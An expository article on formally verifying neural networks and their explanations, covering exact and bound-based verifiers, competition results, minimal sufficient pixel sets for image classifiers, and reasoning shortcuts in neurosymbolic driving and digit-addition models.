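# Checking that neural networks behave as their explanations claim: methods that join symbolic reasoning to learned models

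## What an explanation claims and how a network can be checked against it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which are tuned on examples until the outputs are mostly right. Such networks label photographs, play games and write text. Nobody wrote down the rules they follow, and people can learn almost nothing about those rules by reading the weights. Researchers therefore produce explanations of what a network does, such as a highlighted patch of a photograph, a short rule, or a diagram of the parts that produced the output. Each explanation is a claim about the network, and it can be false. One way to test it is to use symbolic methods, which work on explicit statements, rules or programs whose steps a person or a machine can check one by one.

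### Networks and symbols

Inside a network, numbers pass through a series of layers made of nodes. A node multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant of its own, and puts the sum through a simple bent function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If V₁ is the list of values in one layer, W the table of weights and B the list of constants, the next layer is V₂ = ReLU(W·V₁ + B). The bend matters because weighted sums of weighted sums are only more weighted sums, so without it a hundred layers could do no more than one. A very small network, with one input x, two hidden nodes and one output, might compute

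y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 0.5).

Every step is school arithmetic. What defeats the reader is the quantity: VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, has 138 million weights.

Symbolic AI starts from statements that a person wrote or could have written. MYCIN, an early medical program of this type, could show a doctor which of its rules had led to a diagnosis. Such programs were easy to follow, but they were brittle and hard to scale in noisy settings, according to *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of 273 studies that use symbols to explain or constrain networks. Networks have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They learn from raw data and cope with noise, but what they have learned is opaque.

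This is why researchers are interested in neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with an explicit symbolic component. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons relevant here for combining them. First, a solver, which is a program that decides whether a set of logical or arithmetic conditions can all hold at once, can handle problems with millions of variables. Second, a separate rule-checking layer can block an output that breaks a rule, whereas a penalty during training only discourages the network from producing one.

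### Faithful and merely convincing

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation sounds. An explanation can easily have one without the other. Suppose a bank's network refuses a loan and the bank attributes the refusal to the applicant's low income, which a loan officer would find convincing. If the network still refuses at every income when the rest of the form is unchanged, and its output changes only when the postcode does, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. A complete print-out of the weights, on the other hand, is entirely faithful but doesn't help anyone understand the decision. So asking people whether they find an explanation helpful, though worthwhile, can't establish whether it is true.

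What a faithful explanation must match depends on what it is about. Some explanations identify part of the input as enough to settle the answer, for example that income and existing debt decided a loan refusal whatever the other fields contained. This can be checked by holding income and debt fixed, varying everything else, and looking for a case where the network approves the loan. If no such case exists, the two fields are sufficient, and if neither can be dropped, they are called a minimal sufficient set.

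Other explanations are about concepts and rules. A concept is a human-named quantity, such as "in steady work", that a model computes on the way to its answer. An explanation might be that the network refuses anyone who is not in steady work. Either the rule or the meaning of the concept can be wrong. In a neurosymbolic system, people can read the rule, so they can trust the trace from concept to answer. But Marra and colleagues point out that this trace does not explain how the network produced its concepts. A model may even attach the wrong meanings to its concepts and still give right answers under the rules, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut.

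Explanations of internal mechanism go further and describe the algorithm that particular nodes carry out. Outputs alone cannot confirm such an explanation, so the check must also examine the network's internal computation. For x between 0 and 1, the small network above computes (x + 1) − (x + 0.5), which is always 0.5. A network that ignores x and returns the constant 0.5 behaves identically on that range, but a correct explanation of one network's mechanism would be wrong for the other.

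### Testing and proving

The easiest way to check an explanation is to test the network on some inputs. A single counterexample refutes a general claim, but the claim can still be false after many successful tests. For example, three ReLU nodes can produce an output that is flat except for a spike over one narrow interval. If that interval covers one ten-thousandth of the input range, a thousand random tests will miss it about nine times in ten. This example has only one input, and random tests cover the input space even more sparsely when there are more, such as the 3,072 in a small colour photograph.

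The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose original design relied on a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Engineers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU nodes, that together fit in under three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) noted that earlier certification work had run 1.5 million simulated encounters. They argued that simulation could not rule out faults in a function with a continuous range of inputs, and they wanted a proof that covered every input.

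A verifier is a tool that attempts such proofs. It takes a network and a specification, which is a formal statement of what to prove. A specification normally consists of a set of inputs and a condition on the output. For the aircraft, the set might be all encounters with the intruder directly ahead, within stated ranges of distance and speed, and the condition might be that "clear of conflict" never gets the best score. The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the set whose output breaks the condition. If it finds one, the property is false. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the set, including those never tested. Often it runs out of time before doing either.

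The loan explanation has this structure. The input set is every form with this applicant's income and debt, and the condition is refusal. Claims about concepts or mechanisms take more work to put in this structure.

### Solving exactly

ReLU networks allow an exact search because each node has only two modes. An active node has a positive sum and passes it on, while an inactive node has a negative sum and returns zero. Once the mode of every node is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which standard algorithms solve quickly. A verifier could therefore check every combination of modes, but n nodes have 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 nodes of one ACAS Xu network.

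Reluplex delays these choices as long as it can. It runs the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear problems, lets ReLU nodes temporarily hold inconsistent values, and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only when a node has needed five repairs. It also tightens the range of values each node can take, which often determines, without a split, whether a node is active. Katz and colleagues observed that splitting about a tenth of the nodes often settled the rest. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, the general-purpose logic solvers Z3 and CVC4 finished none, the commercial optimiser Gurobi finished three, and Reluplex finished all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

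Harder properties still take a long time to prove. Proving one of them for 41 networks took four and a half days of computing and 1.5 million splits, and the search timed out on the other four networks.

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so it is likely to be slow in the worst case. A method that was always fast would also solve a large family of logic puzzles quickly, and nobody has a method that does. The proof turns a puzzle into a network. A puzzle has true-or-false variables a, b, c and so on, and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Solving it means finding an assignment that makes every clause true. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 standing for true. The example clause becomes the node ReLU(c − a − b), which equals 1 for the one assignment that breaks the clause (a = 0, b = 0, c = 1) and 0 for every other assignment. The first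 output is 1 minus the sum of all the clause nodes, so it reaches 1 only when no clause fails.

That leaves inputs between 0 and 1, such as 0.5, which mean nothing in the puzzle. To rule them out, a second output sums x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. This expression is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The verifier then checks whether any input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. Any such input is a solution to the puzzle, and if there is none, the puzzle has no solution.

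This is a statement about the worst case, and plenty of real networks are much kinder than that.

### Bounding

The alternative to exact search is to calculate lower and upper limits on each node's value by passing the whole input range through the network, layer by layer. The result is a certified bound, a limit proved to hold for every input in the range. This takes little more computation than running the network, but the bound can be very loose.

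Suppose again that y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 0.5), with x from 0 to 1, and that a verifier tries to prove that y is positive by bounding each term separately. The first term lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0.5 and 1.5, so y must lie between 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that y is positive, although y is 0.5 throughout. They are loose because they ignore that both terms depend on the same x. For y to equal −0.5, x would have to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second.

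Splitting the input range into smaller pieces tightens the bound. On a piece of width w, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.5 − w. Halves give a bound of exactly 0, just short of a proof, while thirds give about 0.17, which is enough. This takes little computation for one input, but splitting each of the 3,072 values in a small photograph into thirds would produce 3³⁰⁷² pieces.

A verifier can get tighter bounds by tracking how each node's value depends on the input. Both sums in the example are positive over the whole range, so both nodes are always active and the verifier can replace them with x + 1 and x + 0.5. The x then cancels, and the bound is exactly 0.5. When a node's sum z can have either sign, modern tools bound ReLU(z) between two straight lines. If z runs from −0.5 to 0.5, for example, ReLU(z) is never above 0.5(z + 0.5) and never below αz, for any slope α from 0 to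 1. The tool can carry these lines through later layers, as it did x, and adjust α to get the tightest result. If the bound is still too loose, the tool picks an uncertain node, splits it into its active and inactive cases, and bounds each case separately. This method, called branch and bound, becomes exact if it splits every uncertain node. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, works this way on graphics processors, and its β parameters carry the constraint from each split into the bounds.

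### Where verifiers stand

The field has run an annual contest since 2020, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, about 94 per cent, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built over two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 3,108. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, some of which had taken days in 2017, with under two minutes allowed for each.

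The overall figure hides a good deal of variation:

| Benchmark | Networks | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 aircraft networks, about 13,000 weights each | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16 | one image classifier, 138 million weights | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | two image classifiers, 2.5 to 3.8 million weights | 160 of 200 |
| Certified training | six image classifiers trained to resist small changes | 38 of 60 |
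| Vision transformers | two image classifiers, about 70,000 weights each | 123 of 200 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends more on the number of nodes whose mode the input set leaves undecided than on the network's size. Some of the VGG-16 questions let only a single pixel vary, so most of that very large network has few undecided nodes. One benchmark rewrites networks to compute exactly the same function with more undecided nodes, and the same property becomes harder to prove. The transformers, the architecture behind language models, are tiny here (two or three layers, about 60 per cent accuracy), yet well over a third of the questions about them remain open. In *Logic and Neural Networks*, the report of a February 2025 seminar, Belle, Benedikt and colleagues judged that verification did not scale to the very deep networks in everyday use, and the 2026 results give little reason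 to revise that for language models.

The tool ACT is an apparent exception because it proved all 200 transformer questions, but its perfect score deserves some suspicion. The benchmark's creators had filtered out nearly every question with a findable counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound tools. A program that always printed "proved" would have scored about as well. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the contest.

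Verifiers, like other software, have bugs. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. Eight of the thirteen tools were penalised at least once, including α,β-CROWN, which received one penalty. To catch errors, the organisers include 100 logic puzzles turned into networks much as described above, with the answers known in advance, and three tools made errors on them. Some "holds" results are also not proofs. SobolBox samples inputs and reports that a property holds when it finds no violation, a method its developer openly calls unsound. It received two penalties for this on one benchmark of 21 questions.

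### What a proof leaves open

Most of these proofs assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but real networks round. With x = 0.1, ordinary double-precision arithmetic makes the small network's output 0.5000000000000001, so "y is exactly 0.5" is provable for the formula but false for the program. Rounding rarely matters, but it can when a property holds by only a tiny margin. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) goes further, arguing that existing methods cannot certify that the software itself is free of faults. It proposes verifying the network's C code instead, and supplies 912 test problems with networks of up to 170,000 weights.

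The specification can also miss what people meant. Katz and colleagues tried to prove that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower, and found violations in 35 networks. They then judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so the flaw was in the property. In a competition benchmark on sentence classifiers, the proofs cover every point in a box around the numerical codes of a sentence and its paraphrases. A separate language model produces those codes, and nothing guarantees that the code for a new paraphrase will fall inside the box.

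Any check of a network, including the nine cases that follow, raises four questions: what is claimed, what the check examined, which inputs the result covers, and what it assumes. For the aircraft, the claim is that the system never advises "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead. The check compared output scores in 42 of the 45 networks, over fixed ranges of distance, angle and speed. Reluplex ran on floating-point numbers, so the check assumed that rounding did not affect the result. Katz and colleagues say that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee a sound result.

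## An image classifier and the pixels said to decide its answer

The usual explanation of an image classifier's answer is a copy of the image with some pixels coloured in. The claim is that these pixels decided the answer. Checking the claim requires a definition of "decided", and the most popular methods don't use the one most people have in mind.

### Scores that can mislead

LIME and SHAP, from 2016 and 2017, are the best-known methods for producing such pictures. Both give a score to every input feature, meaning a pixel in an image or a column in a table of data. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a weighted sum of the features to the outputs. Each feature's weight is its score. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It reveals the features one by one, measures how much each one changes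 the model's average output, and averages these changes over all possible orders.

LIME and SHAP test a model on altered copies of an input, which tend to look unlike real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this difference in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They built a model for records of criminal defendants that used only race when a record looked real, and an irrelevant column when it looked like an altered copy. LIME ranked the irrelevant column as most important, although race decided the real cases. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool.

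Scores can mislead even when no one manipulates them. Marques-Silva and Huang argued in *Explainability Is Not a Game* (2024) that even exact Shapley scores can rank features that play no part in an answer above the features that force it. A tiny invented model can illustrate this.

It has two yes-or-no inputs, a and b. The output is 1 whenever a = 1, 0 when a = 0 and b = 1, and 4 when both are 0. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, and a = 1 alone guarantees this.

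With neither input known, the average output over the four cases is 1.5. Learning that a = 1 moves the average to 1, learning that b = 1 moves it to 0.5, and learning both gives 1. So a contributes −0.5 if it is learned first and +0.5 if it is learned second, and its score is the average of the two, 0, even though a = 1 forces the output. The contributions for b are −1 and 0, so its score is −0.5. SHAP scores correctly measure how far each feature shifts the average output, but they don't show which features decided the answer.

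Anchors, a 2018 method from the team behind LIME, comes closer because it searches for a set of features that almost always keeps the answer the same, but it estimates "almost always" from samples. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) tested Anchors on 100 images from each of three collections. The sets Anchors found were actually sufficient to keep the answer the same for only 25 per cent of the handwritten digits, 17 per cent of the traffic signs and 3 per cent of the images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

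### Sets that force the answer

Logic offers a stricter definition. Take an input x, a classifier f, and a range within which each feature may vary. A set S of features is sufficient if the following holds for every input x′ in the range:

if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x′) = f(x).

The whole input is always sufficient, so only smaller sets are informative. As in the loan example, an abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that none of its features can be dropped without making it insufficient. It need not be the smallest sufficient set, although people often describe it that way, because an input can have several abductive explanations of different sizes. Finding the smallest usually takes too much computation for images.

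Here is a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, where the sign of y gives the class:

y = ReLU(x₁ + 0.2·x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

At the point (1, 0.5), y is 1.1. If x₁ stays at 1 while x₂ varies, the second term is always zero, because x₂ − 1 is never positive, and the first term is at least 1. So y stays positive and {x₁} is sufficient. If x₂ stays at 0.5, setting x₁ = 0 gives y = 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, which flips the class, so {x₂} is not sufficient. The same point shows that the empty set is not sufficient either, so {x₁} is the only abductive explanation.

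The standard algorithm for larger inputs starts with every feature fixed and goes through them one at a time. At each step, it frees the current feature, keeps the previously freed ones free, and calls a verifier to try to prove that the class cannot change. The feature stays free if the proof succeeds and is fixed again if the verifier finds a counterexample. In the toy network, freeing x₁ produces the counterexample (0, 0.5), so x₁ is fixed again. When x₂ is freed, the verifier proves that the class cannot change, so the result is {x₁}.

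One pass is enough to guarantee that no pixel can be dropped from the final explanation. Suppose pixel 40 is in it. When the algorithm tested pixel 40, some pixels were already free, and freeing pixel 40 as well let the verifier find an image with a different label. The algorithm never again fixes a pixel that it has successfully freed, so those pixels are still free at the end, and freeing pixel 40 now would allow the same image. Each pixel in the explanation therefore has its own counterexample, an altered image that shows why the pixel has to stay.

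*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied this to image networks, using Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, as the verifier. For handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, the average explanation had 181 pixels and took just under three minutes to compute. For traffic signs, the averages were 357 pixels and about 14 minutes.

The resulting pictures sometimes include areas that a highlight chosen to look convincing would probably leave out. For a handwritten "2", the explanation contains part of the stroke and also patches of empty background, because white pixels there could turn the digit into a "0" or a "3". Wu and colleagues also explained a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line, and some of those explanations included bare tarmac at the bottom of the frame, presumably because the absence of a line there is informative too.

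### The neighbourhood and the order

In the image experiments, the guarantee that the answer holds "whatever the others do" applies only if the other pixels change slightly, by at most 5 per cent of the brightness range for the VeriX digits and 0.5 per cent for the traffic signs.

The choice of neighbourhood can change the explanation completely. In the toy network, if each input may move by less than 0.6 from (1, 0.5), y stays positive even with both inputs free, so the explanation is the empty set. It becomes {x₁} again only with a wider range. Wu and colleagues saw the same effect with an image of a "0". Every pixel was free at 1 per cent, and more pixels had to stay fixed as they widened the range. They therefore run the method at many sizes and colour each pixel by how much change it tolerates. This shows the user how the result depends on the size chosen, but it multiplies the computing.

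Some comparisons are also less fair than they look. Wu and colleagues tested Anchors by keeping the pixels it selected and pasting other images behind them. Only 37 of 100 digit explanations held up under a thousand such replacements, against a reported 100 per cent for VeriX. But the VeriX figure covers only changes of at most 5 per cent, and replacing the background is much harsher.

The explanation also depends on the order in which the algorithm tries to free features. Suppose a model answers "yes" if a is true, or if b and c are both true, and all three are true in the input. If the algorithm tries a first, it can free it because b and c still force the answer, and it ends with {b, c}. If it starts with b and c, it ends with {a}. Both are correct abductive explanations, yet they share no features. So a proof that a set of pixels forces the answer doesn't rule out a different set that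 also forces it.

In practice, researchers try to free the least influential pixels first, because that order tends to give small sets. VeriX estimates influence by changing one pixel at a time and watching the network's confidence, which gave sets of 181 pixels on digits, compared with 294 for a random order. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) object in *FAME* that this is circular, since a good order requires knowing which features matter, and the explanation was supposed to reveal that. A bad order still gives a valid explanation, though a larger one.

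### Making the search cheaper

The standard algorithm makes one verifier call per pixel, and each call can take exponential time. Recent work has tried to reduce both the number of calls and the time each one takes.

Bassan and colleagues shrink the network by merging nodes that behave alike. They keep track of the error this introduces, so the small network outputs a range for each class that is certain to contain the original network's value. A set of features that is sufficient for the small network is therefore sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, they run the counterexample through the original network. If it is a counterexample there too, the feature stays in the explanation. Otherwise the merging was too coarse, so they split some nodes and try again.

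The paper illustrates this, with slightly simplified arithmetic, on a network with three inputs and three hidden nodes. With two inputs fixed, the merged network's output is between 12 and 28 for class 1 and between 31 and 59 for class 2. The ranges don't overlap, so the answer is guaranteed to be class 2. With only one input fixed, the ranges become 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap, so the proof fails. Splitting one node back out narrows them to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which proves that fixing the single input is enough to guarantee class 2. On real images, the method reached the same explanation as the standard algorithm in 36 to 56 per cent less time. The traffic signs still took nearly three hours per image on average.

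*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) introduces FaVeX, which leaves the network unchanged and avoids repeating work. It first tries to free pixels in large batches, halving a batch when the proof fails, and switches to one pixel at a time once even a single pixel fails. Because consecutive proof attempts differ by only a pixel or so, FaVeX can start a new proof from the case splits that worked in the last one. It can also look for a counterexample by changing only the newly freed pixel in the previous near miss.

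The gains are large on small networks. For a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLU nodes, the average time fell from 477 seconds with batch halving alone to 30 seconds, while the explanations stayed at 287 pixels. Most of the improvement came from the narrower counterexample search. Reusing case splits helped on the small networks but not the larger ones.

Proving separately that each of two pixels can be freed doesn't justify freeing both, because freeing them together may still change the answer. FAME addresses this with linear bounds of the kind that verifiers compute. The bounds give a margin by which the winning class beats each rival and a limit on how much each pixel could reduce that margin.

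Suppose the margins over two rival classes are 10 and 20, and freeing each of three pixels could reduce them by at most (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3). Freeing all three could reduce the first margin by 12, which is too much. FAME starts with the pixel whose largest percentage reduction of any margin is smallest, here the third at 30 per cent, and then adds the first at 40 per cent. Together they could reduce the margins by at most 5 and 11, so one calculation frees both, and the second pixel stays fixed for now. FAME then recomputes the bounds for the smaller problem, which makes them tighter, and repeats. At the end, an exact verifier can check the pixels that are still fixed.

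Boumazouza and colleagues report that their explanations are consistently smaller than those of VeriX+, the 2024 successor to VeriX, but their results are mixed. On a small convolutional network that classifies digits, their full procedure cut the average explanation from 160 features to 114 and the average time from 57 seconds to 34. On a fully connected traffic-sign network, it was six times faster, but the explanations grew from 313 features to 333. Both networks are tiny, with at most a few dozen nodes after any convolutional layers.

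The harder test used ResNet-2B, a network for colour photographs that has five convolutional layers. The exact method always ran out of time or memory on it. A single pass of FAME freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average, because the starting bounds were very loose. Repeating the passes freed an average of 476 pixels in about 32 minutes. The complete procedure adds a stage that can only free more pixels, yet its reported average is lower, at 241, probably because the two averages cover different sets of images.

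### When the verifier gives up

The proof that an explanation cannot be made smaller assumes that the verifier always reaches an answer. If the verifier returns "don't know" for a pixel, the algorithm keeps that pixel. The explanation is still sufficient, but it may include pixels that a stronger verifier would have shown to be unnecessary.

The toy network shows how this happens. Let each input move by up to 0.55, so that x₁ lies between 0.45 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The true minimum of y is 0.1, so no input needs to be held fixed. A verifier that bounds the two terms separately gets at least 0.45 for the first and at most 0.55 for the second, so it can prove only that y is at least −0.1. It therefore keeps an unnecessary feature in the explanation. When Wu and colleagues replaced their exact verifier with one that only computes bounds, the average digit explanation grew from 181 pixels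 to 331.

De Palma and colleagues tried a larger network, CNN-7, which has 230,000 ReLU nodes and 17 million weights, and limited each verifier call to 60 seconds. After four hours per image, the standard definition gave digit explanations of 452 pixels. The verifier had not found a counterexample for any of those pixels, so none had been shown to be necessary.

They respond by changing the definition. A verifier-optimal robust explanation sorts the pixels into three groups: those the verifier proved free, those for which it found a counterexample, and those it could not resolve. The algorithm leaves the unresolved pixels free in later calls instead of fixing them, so the search for counterexamples can change more pixels and starts to succeed. If the verifier always reaches an answer, the unresolved group is empty and the new definition matches the old one.

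| Network and images | Definition | Pixels in explanation | With a counterexample | Unresolved | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-3, digits | standard | 248 | 0 | 248 | 45 |
| CNN-3, digits | verifier-optimal | 255 | 160 | 94 | 10 |
| CNN-7, digits | standard | 452 | 0 | 452 | 239 |
| CNN-7, digits | verifier-optimal | 457 | 207 | 249 | 74 |
| CNN-7, photographs | standard | 731 | 0 | 731 | 425 |
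| CNN-7, photographs | verifier-optimal | 733 | 467 | 266 | 109 |

CNN-3 is a narrower network with about 25,000 ReLU nodes. The CNN-3 figures are averages over ten images and the CNN-7 figures cover only three, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the contrast between the two definitions is hard to dismiss.

The meaning of the new groups is less clear. De Palma and colleagues give an example with nine measurements from a breast-cancer dataset. Under the standard definition, the verifier frees measurements 1 to 5, finds a counterexample for 6, runs out of time on 7, frees 8, and runs out of time on 9, so the explanation is {6, 7, 9}. Under the new definition, 7 stays free as an unresolved measurement, and the verifier then finds counterexamples for both 8 and 9. The explanation becomes {6, 7, 8, 9}, and 7 is ranked as less important than the other three.

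De Palma and colleagues argue that this is more informative. But once pixel 7 is fixed, pixel 8 provably doesn't matter, and it ranked above pixel 7 only because the verifier timed out on pixel 7. The guarantee that the whole set forces the answer still holds, but the ranking within the set partly reflects the verifier's time limit.

A verifier that wrongly reports a proof does more damage than one that stops without an answer, because the false proof makes the algorithm free a pixel that matters, and every later call builds on the mistake. Each image takes hundreds of calls, so even the rare errors seen in the verification contest are a concern.

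### Explanations too large to read

A person learns very little from a proof that 457 of 784 pixels force the answer "2". De Palma and colleagues concede that the standard explanations for large networks have this problem, and suggest looking first at the pixels that have counterexamples. For one digit, these pixels covered a small part of the image and showed a recognisable change into another digit. On the photographs, however, there were still 467 such pixels on average.

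Asking a narrower question can also give a smaller set. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, point out that mistaking a stop sign for a 60 kph sign is far worse than mistaking it for a no-passing sign. A VeriX explanation rules out both errors, but it may need many pixels only because "no passing" is the closer class. Their tool, ViTaX, takes one dangerous alternative from the user, ranks the pixels by their influence on that confusion, and finds the longest run of pixels, starting from the top of the ranking, that can vary without the dangerous class overtaking the right one. ViTaX highlights the pixels that may change while the rest stay fixed, the reverse of an abductive explanation. The core guarantee covers only the class the user named.

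Even a short abductive explanation leaves out how its features matter. For the toy network, it can state that x₁ = 1 is enough to determine the class, but not that y is positive exactly when x₁ > 0.4·x₂. In *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues survey methods that aim to find conditions like this inequality, which they call space explanations. The methods start from a solver's proof that a given input cannot change class, and extract a looser condition that still guarantees the class.

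One example from Kolárik and colleagues is a network with three inputs, each between 0 and 4, evaluated at the point (1, 1, 3). The abductive explanation fixes x₁ at 1 and x₃ at 3, which covers only a line of inputs. The rule x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4 guarantees the same class and covers a three-dimensional region. They acknowledge that such rules get harder to read as they become more general, and with hundreds of pixels they can be long lists of inequalities. One of their suggestions for images is a picture that shades each pixel by how far the rule lets it vary.

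## A driving model whose rules are right and whose concepts are wrong

Explanations made of hundreds of pixels are hard to read, so some researchers build the explanation into the model. A network turns the image into a handful of named concepts, and fixed rules derive the answer from them. If the car stops, anyone can look up which concepts the network found and which rule they triggered. Proponents say such a model explains itself, but reading the rules doesn't show whether the concepts match their names.

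### From image to concepts to answer

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026) call this design a neurosymbolic predictor in their survey of the problem, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. It has a concept extractor, which is a neural network, and an inference layer, which applies the rules. Their main example is a simplified version of BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images. The concepts include "red light" and "pedestrian", and the rule is that the car must stop if either is present and may go otherwise.

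Networks are rarely certain, so the rules have to work with probabilities. DeepProbLog, a programming language from 2018 and the best-known system of this type, adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to an answer:

P(answer | image) = sum of P(concepts | image) over every combination of concepts for which the rules give that answer.

The standard exercise is adding two handwritten digits. Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being an 8, and the second 0.9 of being a 5 and 0.1 of being a 6. Only 3 + 5 gives a total of 8, so its probability is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Likewise, 9 gets 0.08, 13 gets 0.18 and 14 gets 0.02, so the model answers 8.

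During training, the model gets only the images and the correct total. Training adjusts the weights to make that total more probable. If the total is 8, the easiest way to raise its probability of 0.72 is to raise the probabilities of 3 and 5, so the network learns to recognize digits without digit labels. This is a large part of the method's appeal, because final answers are often easy to collect, while labelling every concept in every image takes a lot of work.

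Two digits have only 100 combinations, but k yes-or-no concepts have 2ᵏ. DeepProbLog therefore compiles the rules in advance into a circuit of additions and multiplications that reuses shared parts of the sum. For the driving rule, the circuit amounts to

P(stop) = 1 − (1 − P(red light)) · (1 − P(pedestrian)).

If the model assigns probability 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, it stops with probability 0.92. Given the concepts, any answer that breaks the rules has probability exactly zero.

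### Stopping for the wrong reason

Suppose the network outputs "red light" whenever the image contains a red light or a pedestrian, and never outputs "pedestrian". The car still stops at every red light and for every pedestrian. Training compares only the final answers, which are all correct, so it doesn't correct the wrong labels. But when the car stops for a pedestrian, the trace shows a red light that isn't there, which misleads anyone who reads it literally.

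Confusing pedestrians with red lights becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network with different rules. Marconato and colleagues imagine an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the road. If a pedestrian steps out and the network outputs "red light", the rules let the ambulance drive on. The survey also cites trained driving models that did make this error.

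The driving model has taken a reasoning shortcut, reaching right answers from wrong concepts. More exactly, let g be the true concepts in an image, α(g) the concepts that the network outputs for them, and β the rules that turn concepts into an answer. The reading α is a shortcut if it differs from the true one and yet

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

Philosophers and computer scientists call the general difficulty of tying symbols to the things they stand for the symbol grounding problem.

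Even a simple rule can allow many shortcuts. Three combinations lead to "stop": a red light alone, a pedestrian alone, or both. A network that reads the scene as a whole can map each combination to any of the three without changing the answer, which allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, 26 of them wrong. Switching to another type of neurosymbolic predictor doesn't help much. Marconato and colleagues compare four families, which all allow the same shortcuts of this kind because they apply the same rules once the concepts are certain.

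This matters to people who read the model's explanations, reuse its concepts, or want to prove something about them, but not to someone who only wants correct answers on the kind of data the model trained on.

### Five digits and four sums

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives an example small enough to work out completely. A model takes images of the digits 0 to 4 and trains on only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. It classifies each image separately and may output any digit from 0 to 4.

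The first sum forces it to read a 0 as 0, and the second then forces it to read a 1 as 1. The other two sums leave some freedom. If the model reads a 2 as c, it must read a 3 as 5 − c and a 4 as 6 − c. With c = 0 or 1, the reading of a 4 would be 6 or 5, which are not available. That leaves c = 2, 3 or 4:

| Reading of the images 2, 3, 4 | Result for 2 + 3 | Result for 2 + 4 | Result for 3 + 4, never trained |
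|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 (correct) | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3, 2, 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 4, 1, 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

So exactly two wrong readings fit every training sum. If the four sums are equally common, a model with either wrong reading gets all of the totals right but only half of the digits.

More images of the same four sums would not favour one reading over another, because all three give the correct totals the highest possible probability. Marconato and colleagues state the general result that if the rules map different concept combinations to the same answer and the network is flexible enough, the true concepts are not the only optimum, even with unlimited data.

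Adding a new kind of sum to the training data does help, because one example of 3 + 4 = 7 rules out both wrong readings. If the training data cover all pairs of digits and the network reads each image separately, digit addition has no shortcuts. New combinations do not help the driving model, because its rule treats pedestrians and red lights the same way. A network that swaps the two would still fit training images with every possible mixture of them.

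Weaker supervision makes it easier for a model to satisfy the rules with the wrong concepts. Marra and colleagues describe a task with three images of digits, where the only training signal is that the first two digits must add up to the third. A model can satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0.

Trained models can get nearly all their concepts wrong. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) reports F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false detections, for the concepts DeepProbLog learned. The average over concepts was 4 per cent on MNIST-EvenOdd, a digit-addition benchmark that includes only some pairs of digits, and 25 per cent on Kand-Logic, which is about patterns of coloured shapes. Guessing among ten digits would score roughly 10 per cent, so the addition model did worse than chance, as one would expect if the network had consistently learned the wrong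 digits. Accuracy on the totals does not reveal this.

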